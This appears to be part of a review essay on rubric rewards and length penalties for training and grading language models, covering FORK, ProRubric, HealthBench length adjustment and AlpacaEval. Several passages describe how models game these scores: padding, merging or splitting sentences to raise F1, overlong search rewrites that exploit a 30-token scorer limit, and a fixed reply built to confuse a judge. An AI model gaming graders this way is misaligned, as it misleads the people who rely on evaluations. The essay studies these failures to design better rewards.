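The model trained on rules written in advance lost four in five comparisons on RubricHub under the main prompt but won nearly nine in ten under the second. FORK with β = 1.25 had the highest win rate there, at 89.3%. On HealthBench it reached 84.6%, behind holistic preference. FORK did well under both prompts, unlike most of the other methods. The researchers left the coverage rewards out of the second comparison because their win rates were so low under the main prompt. The rules written in advance also had a low win rate under that prompt, so it would have been worth checking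 whether coverage training also does better with a judge who values detail.

Different judge models can also disagree about the same answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judge models compared science answers from before and after ordinary rubric training, without seeing the rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. On medical questions both preferred the untrained model, so the finding that coverage training makes medical answers worse is better supported than any particular win rate.

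### Can the grader tell what an answer needs?

The hardest thing to grade was whether a sentence was needed. Ryu and colleagues had five candidate graders judge 40 answers and compared their judgments with the majority view of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the grader they chose, the correlation was 0.853 on overall preference, 0.719 on whether an answer met a criterion, 0.703 on factual correctness, and only 0.534 on whether a sentence was needed. No candidate did better than 0.575 on that last measure.

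This is why FORK replaces the direct question with credits and a threshold. The correlation on the threshold judgment was 0.760, but the comparison left out the step that matches sentences to criteria. A sentence that the grader fails to match gets no credit, whatever the threshold is.

A deletion test gives some evidence on the matching. The researchers took 40 untrained answers, with 723 sentences in all, and deleted first the sentences that FORK had labelled unneeded, then the rest. Recall barely fell until 40% of the sentences were gone. When the grader had instead judged need directly, recall declined gradually. FORK had labelled 51% of the sentences unneeded, so most but not all of those could be deleted with little loss of recall.

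The test is partly circular, though, because FORK labels a sentence as unneeded when it contributes little to the rubric, and the test then measures whether deleting that sentence lowers the rubric score. The result can show whether the matching works, but not whether a reader would miss the sentence.

### Useful content that the rubric omits

A sentence that earns no credit never counts as needed, however helpful it is. The limewater rubric from Rezaei and colleagues gives no points for adding that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, though they consider this useful. FORK treats that addition the same as the unnecessary one about calcium carbonate. Adding either as a second sentence would halve the precision of a one-sentence answer and lower its F1 from 1 to 0.67.

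Ryu and colleagues recognize the problem in the prompt for one of their other variants, where they tell the grader that a sentence without credit may be padding, but may also be a qualifier, an example or a relevant point that the rubric didn't ask for. FORK's threshold rule doesn't distinguish padding from these other kinds of sentences.

The obvious remedy is a more complete rubric. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a way to find gaps: a model writes an answer that meets every criterion, and another prompt is used to identify concrete things the answer still lacks, such as numbers, caveats, safety issues and follow-up steps. Such a check matters more under FORK, because the model loses points for including good content that the rubric omits, whereas a coverage reward only fails to reward it.

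Partial credit is another option. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares each claim in a caption with the video and with a reference caption. A claim that matches the reference gets full credit toward precision, and a true claim that the reference lacks gets half. These extra claims also earn some credit toward recall, but only up to the number of reference claims the caption is missing. Without that cap, the model padded its captions with correct but redundant details.

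Suppose the reference has ten claims and a caption has eight, of which six match the reference and two are false. Gao and colleagues give precision a weight of 0.7 and recall 0.3. If we ignore their categories and length penalty, adding one true claim that isn't in the reference would lower the reward by 0.058 if the claim got no credit, and by 0.014 if it got half credit. Half credit makes the reduction about a quarter as large, but the extra claim still lowers the reward. Nobody appears to have tried this with rubrics for written answers, which have no video to check extra details against.

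### What happens to summaries, examples and explanations?

None of the FORK experiments counted summaries, examples or explanations before and after training, so the effects described here are inferences from the scoring rules.

A closing summary should always lower the share of sentences that count. Suppose three sentences each meet one criterion and have a credit of 1.00. A final sentence that repeats all three points takes half the credit for each, so the originals keep 0.50 each and the summary gets 1.50. If the threshold is 0.50 or lower, the grader should remove the summary as a duplicate, so three of the four sentences count. If the threshold is higher, the three originals fail and only the summary counts, because the prompt allows comparisons only with earlier sentences that passed. An opening summary is safer, since the grader removes later duplicates and keeps later sentences that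 add something new.

An example in its own sentence earns credit only if it supplies something a criterion asks for, but a correct example within a needed sentence does not lower the score even if no criterion asks for it.

Whether an explanation earns credit depends on how the rubric's writer divided up the answer. If a criterion asks only for a recommendation, a separate sentence giving the reason may earn nothing, and the prompt treats a point repeated with a generic reason attached as a duplicate. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) includes advice to give supporting details and reasoning their own criteria, which would let them earn credit here. FORK doesn't remove all explanation, as the sample answer about coughing still describes three ways allergies cause it.

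When the score counts sentences, a model can also raise it by changing where they end. In the answer with 12 good sentences out of 20, joining the other eight into one long sentence would raise F1 from 0.545 to 0.649 without removing any content, provided the program that splits the answer into sentences leaves that one whole. Splitting one good sentence into four would raise F1 to 0.566, as long as each part's share of the credit still passes the threshold. The sample answer about coughing has a 69-word sentence covering a physical examination, allergy tests, three kinds of medicine, humidifiers and cigarette smoke. One example can't show that training caused this, but average sentence length would be worth tracking.

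### When an easy point replaces a hard one

FORK penalizes extra content but still computes recall by adding up individual criteria, so an answer that misses the key decision can make up the lost recall by meeting easier criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which changes the recall side instead. It sorts a checklist into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for example, the answer would delay urgent care.

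Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and a model has a 0.3 chance of meeting each of the first two, independently. Even if it is certain to meet the third, it has only a 0.09 chance of earning the group's credit, which requires all three. Under a weighted sum, meeting the third would earn a third of that credit regardless of the other two. Grouping the criteria this way therefore gives little reward for scattered easy points.

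When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires a referral that isn't buried in text. The model trained on ProRubric met both in 5,300 characters. Across the test questions, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria with ProRubric and 26.0 with the weighted sum. Its rubric coverage was also higher with ProRubric (35.0 against 32.1), but its score on the physicians' criteria was still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Ryu and colleagues used a different starting model and did not report a score on the physicians' criteria for FORK, so it isn't clear whether penalizing unneeded sentences would recover more of the loss than grouping the criteria does.

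## What happens when a score is adjusted for or divided by length?

FORK depends on a grader that can tell which sentences an answer needs, and graders are not very good at that. Counting characters is much easier. An evaluator can score an answer in the usual way and then subtract points for its length, or divide the score by the length. Both methods penalize padding, but they also penalize warnings and explanations that the reader would want.

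### A constant price per character

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the simplest version, which the company applies to its health benchmarks. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. Longer answers lose points for every additional 500 characters, and shorter ones gain points at the same rate:

adjusted score = score − price × (length − 2,000) / 500

On a scale of 0 to 100, the length penalty is 2.99 points on HealthBench and 3.92 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 of its most difficult conversations. It is 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with clinicians, and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, where every model already scores about 95. The prompts don't mention the penalty.

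GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 on HealthBench with answers that averaged 4,222 characters. That is 2,222 more than the reference length, so the length adjustment lowers its score by 13.3 points to 50.9. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6, but its answers averaged 1,764 characters, so the adjustment raises its score by 1.4 points to 57.0.

| Model | Unadjusted score | Average characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
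| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 1,930 | 55.8 |

After the length adjustment, GPT-5.1 drops from first place to last on HealthBench, and GPT-5, the oldest of the eight models, comes first. By this measure, OpenAI's models made no progress on the benchmark between GPT-5 and July 2026, when the company published these scores, before its GPT-6 models came out. OpenAI thinks HealthBench is close to the point where noise hides any real differences, and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest score on that benchmark both with the adjustment (60.5) and without it (64.1).

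The adjustment can also decide whether a new model counts as an improvement. OpenAI reports better performance on HealthBench Hard for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, and the length-adjusted score rose from 31.5 to 33.1. But the unadjusted score fell from 33.8 to 31.1. The newer model met less of the rubric in fewer characters, so it counts as better on this benchmark only if the length penalty is about right.

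### When is a sentence worth its price?

Suppose a sentence incurs a penalty of t points and has a probability p of meeting a criterion worth g points. Adding it raises the expected score if p is greater than t / g.

On HealthBench, the length adjustment subtracts about 0.6 points for a 100-character sentence. If a rubric has eight equally weighted positive criteria, meeting one earns 12.5 points, so a sentence breaks even when its chance of meeting a criterion is just under 5%. The adjustment discourages sentences that will almost certainly earn nothing, but adding a tip with a one in ten chance of matching a criterion still raises the expected score.

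In the running example of forty possible claims, suppose an answer gains one point for each supported claim and loses a fixed amount for every claim, supported or not.

| Claims made | Price 0.2 | Price 0.5 | Price 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 6.0 | −3.0 |
| 40 | 14.0 | 2.0 | −10.0 |

With a penalty of 0.2 per claim, the model should make thirty claims and leave out only the last group, whose chance of being correct is too low to offset the penalty. It should make twenty claims if the penalty is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.8.

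In this example, penalizing true claims as well as false ones doesn't change which answer is best, though it may sound unfair. Each supported claim scores 1 minus a penalty of 0.2, so it adds 0.8 to the total, while each unsupported claim subtracts 0.2. These values are 0.8 times those under a rule that penalizes only unsupported claims, by 0.25 each, so the same answer scores highest under both rules.

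The unfairness appears when points come from a rubric. The rubric for the child's fever takes off 8 points for recommending aspirin but gives none for warning against it. Adding a 60-character warning would therefore lower the score by about 0.36 points under HealthBench's length penalty. A false statement of the same length that the rubric's writer had not foreseen would lower it by the same amount. A penalty for unsupported claims would at least distinguish the two.

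The length penalty also depends on wording. Giving the reason for a recommendation might double the length of the sentence without meeting another criterion, so a model can score higher by writing in clipped phrases and leaving out its reasons. Under FORK, a correct explanation inside a needed sentence does not lower the score.

The bonus for short answers is a smaller problem than it seems. An empty answer would get 12 points on HealthBench and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard, nearly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's adjusted score there, before any deductions for omissions. But changing the reference length from 2,000 characters would only add or subtract the same amount for every answer. Unless scores have a minimum or maximum, the penalty per character can affect which of two answers wins, but the reference length can't.

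### How do evaluators set the price?

The usual method is to ask models for shorter and longer answers and measure how much the score changes. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail for Med Evidence Bench, which adapted it from HealthBench Professional. Med Evidence Bench has 1,217 open-ended questions in Chinese, with rubrics written by physicians. Some questions are short clinical scenarios and others are complete laboratory reports from real patients. An answer's score is the share of rubric points it earns, from 0 to 1, or zero if it contains a listed safety error.

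The researchers took a third of the questions and asked two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, for an interpretation that was either concise but complete, unspecified in length, or detailed. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 506 characters to 1,905, and Qwen's from 824 to 2,519. The score rose with length for both. For each model and each type of question, the researchers fitted a straight line through the three averages, which gave four slopes:

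| Model | Scenarios, gain per 1,000 characters | Laboratory reports, gain per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.079 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.042 | 0.057 |

The average of the four is 0.058, which the benchmark uses as the length penalty for all ten models. On a 100-point scale, that is 2.9 points per 500 characters. This is almost the same as on HealthBench, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because 500 Chinese characters contain far more content than 500 English ones.

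A straight line relating score to length can't show whether the extra text was any good. Zhao and colleagues point out that the prompts changed the answers' content as well as their length. If a model asked for detail adds a calculation that the patient's doctor needs, that calculation makes the slope steeper, and the evaluator then applies a larger length penalty to every model.

Irrelevant sentences don't meet any criteria, so with an accurate grader they add nothing to a rubric score and can only flatten the slope of score against length. The slope therefore comes entirely from sentences that earned points, some of which were lucky guesses and others what the physicians wanted to see. The adjustment takes away the average gain from saying more, whatever produced it, so extra text raises a model's adjusted score only if it earns points faster than the two test models' extra text did.

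The adjustment changed little on this benchmark. The ranking of the ten models on laboratory reports stayed the same. On the scenarios, Baichuan-M4, a medical system, stayed first with 0.658, but Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 0.442 to 0.456. Their unadjusted scores were so close that a slope about a fifth as steep would have brought them level. The uncertainty about the slope therefore hardly matters for that swap, although it would matter for models whose scores were further apart.

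Zhao and colleagues treat the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis, which seems right for a length penalty based on two models. Adjusted scores can't fall below zero, which would need attention if anyone trained a model on them. An answer with an unadjusted score of 0.05 reaches zero about 870 characters past the reference length, after which more padding doesn't lower its score.

### What happens when developers know the price?

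In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe how their company, TietAI, adapted to the rule. Its medical system uses several language models to research a question, reason about it, write an answer and check it. On HealthBench Professional, one version's answers averaged 4,383 characters. For a later version, TietAI told the models that write and check the answer to keep it within 3,000 characters by removing filler, but no doses, thresholds or warning signs. The average fell to 2,789 characters, and the score from GPT-5.4, the main grader, rose from 0.617 to 0.627.

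The paper credits the gain mainly to a smaller length penalty, so these scores must already include the adjustment. At the official penalty rate, shortening the answers should have raised the score by about 0.047. It rose by only 0.011, so the answers probably lost points on the rubric itself. Adding the penalties back gives unadjusted scores of roughly 0.687 for the longer answers and 0.650 for the shorter ones. These are estimates because the paper gives only one GPT-5.4 score for each version.

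Cruz and Rey-Blanco conclude that the limit did not remove clinical content, partly because the number of answers scoring zero fell from 83 to 80. But that is little evidence about the other 440 or so answers, and the estimated drop of 3.6 points suggests that some content was lost. Their second grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the shorter answers a lower score (0.659, compared with 0.677). They interpret this as a disagreement between the graders, but if the Gemini scores leave out the length penalty, the graders may agree that the shorter answers met less of the rubric.

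None of this shows that the shorter answers were worse for clinicians. A busy doctor might give up a few rubric points to read 1,600 fewer characters. The adjusted gain is well within the margin of error, as each score has a standard error of about 0.023. The comparison with other systems is less fair than it looks, because MDIA's prompts contained a target length chosen to suit the penalty, whereas OpenAI gives its own models no details of the penalty.

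Cruz and Rey-Blanco themselves object that the rule penalizes references, caveats and contraindications that matter in medicine. They suggest asking clinicians how quality changes with length, checking whether the relationship is linear, and exempting references and appendices. The exemption would be easy to adopt, but it would need a firm definition of an appendix, or models could move their padding there.

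The Korean company NAVER built its medical model KMed-31B from Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B-IT, training it partly on rubric rewards and with no explicit limit on length. NAVER reports the model's scores with and without the length adjustment. The scores given here are with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

| Model | Hard, unadjusted | Hard, adjusted | Professional, unadjusted | Professional, adjusted |
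|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 23.0 | 18.5 | 37.9 | 34.2 |
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |

On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B outscores both of the much more expensive proprietary models before the adjustment but falls below both after it. Its answers there averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The adjustment cuts its gain over the original Gemma model by nearly two thirds, from 18.9 points to 6.8, though the remaining gain is still substantial. On HealthBench Professional, where the penalty per character is smaller, the model keeps most of its gain, which falls from 12.3 points to 8.9.

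Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also swap places on HealthBench Professional when scores are adjusted for length. The developers used GPT-5-mini as the grader but took the length penalties from OpenAI, which grades with other models. A grader that scores long answers higher would need a larger penalty, so the exact adjusted scores are somewhat uncertain.

### Why not simply divide by length?

Dividing the score by the number of characters avoids having to estimate how much to penalize each character, but it gives length far too much weight. If all claims are equally long, the number of supported claims per character is precision divided by a constant, so it ranks answers exactly as precision does. The break-even probability for adding a claim is again the precision of the answer so far, and the best answer is the single claim most likely to be supported.

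When claims differ in length, short ones have a further advantage. On the fever rubric, "Give plenty of fluids." earns 7 of the 30 positive points in 22 characters. A 600-character answer that meets all four positive criteria earns over four times as many points, but the four-word answer scores more than six times as high per character, even though it omits doses and when to call a doctor.

Dividing each model's average HealthBench score above by its average length puts GPT-5.6 Sol first, with 31.5 points per 1,000 characters, and GPT-5.6 Luna second, with 28.7. GPT-5, which came first under OpenAI's length adjustment, falls to seventh with 21.7. Apart from GPT-5.4, the models now rank in order from shortest answers to longest. This happens because the unadjusted scores differ by at most 16%, while the longest answers are 2.4 times as long as the shortest.

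Zhao and colleagues use a score of this kind only to set marker sizes in a chart that also shows the ordinary score. This is reasonable because readers can see which models are concise, but the score isn't used to pick the best one.

### Penalties that start at a target length

A softer approach is to reduce the score only when an answer exceeds a target length. Very short answers then get no bonus for their length, so a model gains nothing by stopping after its single best claim.

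Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, used such a penalty at TikTok. Their system is unrelated to the claim-selection method called Core. Their model rewrites a user's search query, taking into account the last video the user watched. The reward measures how well the rewritten query matches videos that people clicked on, compared with videos they ignored. During a pilot, the rewrites kept getting longer while the reward kept improving. The model had learned to name several things the user might mean, which increased the overlap with the clicked videos. The scoring model also read only the first 30 tokens, so going past that limit didn't lower the reward.

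The researchers multiplied the reward by

min(25 / L, 1)^0.05

where L is the length in tokens, and by a further 0.98 if the rewrite hit the 30-token limit. This is a very mild penalty. Even a rewrite that hits the limit loses only about 3% of its reward. But training compares 30 rewrites of each query and learns from the best two and the worst two, so a small difference can change which ones it picks.

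The team trained the model twice on the same week of data, with and without the penalty. The penalty cut the average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens and the share of rewrites that hit the limit from 82% to 38%. The overall reward rose from 1.334 to 1.352, but that figure includes the penalty, which could account for nearly all of the rise. The relevance score for clicked videos is better evidence because it doesn't include the penalty, and it rose from 0.374 to 0.394. Shortening the output did not make it less relevant, at least for these short queries.

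*AffectGPT-RL* compares three penalties for the model that learned to list too many emotion words. The target is the number of words on the reference list, T, and a prediction with C words keeps its full reward if C is no larger than T. Beyond that, the reward is multiplied by one of these factors:

strict: 1 / (C − T + 1)

proportional: T / C

logarithmic: log T / log C

The table applies these factors and the length part of the TikTok penalty to the running example, with one point per supported claim and a target of 20 claims.

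| Claims made | No penalty | TikTok | Logarithmic | Proportional | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| 30 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.5 | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 22.0 | 21.3 | 17.9 | 11.0 | 1.0 |

The model should still make all forty claims under the TikTok penalty, but only thirty under the logarithmic penalty and twenty under the other two. Up to the target, all four penalties reward guessing as much as a plain count of hits does, because an unsupported claim doesn't lower the score.

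Once an answer exceeds the target length, the exponent in the TikTok formula sets the break-even probability, the chance of being right above which a claim is worth adding. With an exponent of λ, that probability is approximately λ times the precision of the answer so far. An exponent of 1 gives the proportional penalty, which has the same threshold as precision, and an exponent of 0 gives no penalty. At 0.05, a claim with a 5% chance of being right is worth adding to almost any answer. The formula worked for short queries, but it would need a much larger exponent to restrain long answers.

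All three penalties in *AffectGPT-RL* stopped the overlong lists and lowered the main test score only slightly, from 68.4 without a penalty to 68.1 with the logarithmic one, 67.8 with the proportional one and 67.6 with the strict one. When the researchers repeated the three penalized runs, the averages were 68.0, 68.1 and 67.7, so the logarithmic and proportional penalties are indistinguishable. The researchers advise against the strict penalty, which halves the reward for a single word over the target and caused the reward to deteriorate during training.

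The logarithmic formula is otherwise the gentlest of the three penalties, but it has a flaw that makes it the harshest when the reference list contains only one word. Log T is then zero, so any prediction with two or more words scores zero.

Length limits are also much easier to set for word lists and search queries than for long answers. A reference list of emotions shows roughly how many words a good predicted list should have, but nobody knows in advance how many characters a good answer about a child's fever needs. A fixed target length therefore has the same weakness as a fixed K in F1@K.

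### Two older designs

Evaluators were using length to estimate precision long before they could ask a language model to check every claim. From 2003, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of tests for search systems, included questions that asked for a definition or a description of a person. Assessors listed the facts a good answer should contain and marked some of them as vital. Each listed fact that an answer contained, vital or not, gave it an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. Precision was 1 if the answer stayed within its total allowance, and otherwise

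precision = allowance / length

An answer with six listed facts and 1,000 characters therefore had a precision of 0.6. Adding a 100-character sentence would raise the expected precision only if the sentence had more than a 60% chance of containing another listed fact, the same threshold as for ordinary precision. For a 50-character sentence, the threshold would be 30%.

Recall counted only the vital facts, so including a useful but non-vital fact increased the length allowance but not recall. This is more forgiving than OpenAI's length penalty, which applies to every character. However, facts that nobody had listed still used up the allowance, just as errors did.

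AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate adjusts a judge's choices for length, rather than a rubric score. Dubois and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024, fit a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from the two models being compared, the question and the difference in length between the answers. They then use it to estimate how often each model would win if the answers were equally long. This win rate stayed flat when Rezaei and colleagues trained on human-written rubrics.

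The correction tries to remove only the part of the judge's preference that length explains, rather than penalize length itself. It has the same problem as the slope for Med Evidence Bench, because a judge may prefer a longer answer for the useful things it adds, while the statistical model records only that the answer was longer.

Adjusting for length also leaves the judge's other weaknesses in place. Zheng, Pang and colleagues later showed that a program that gave the same reply to every question could get one of the highest length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. The reply answered none of the questions and contained text designed to confuse the judge.
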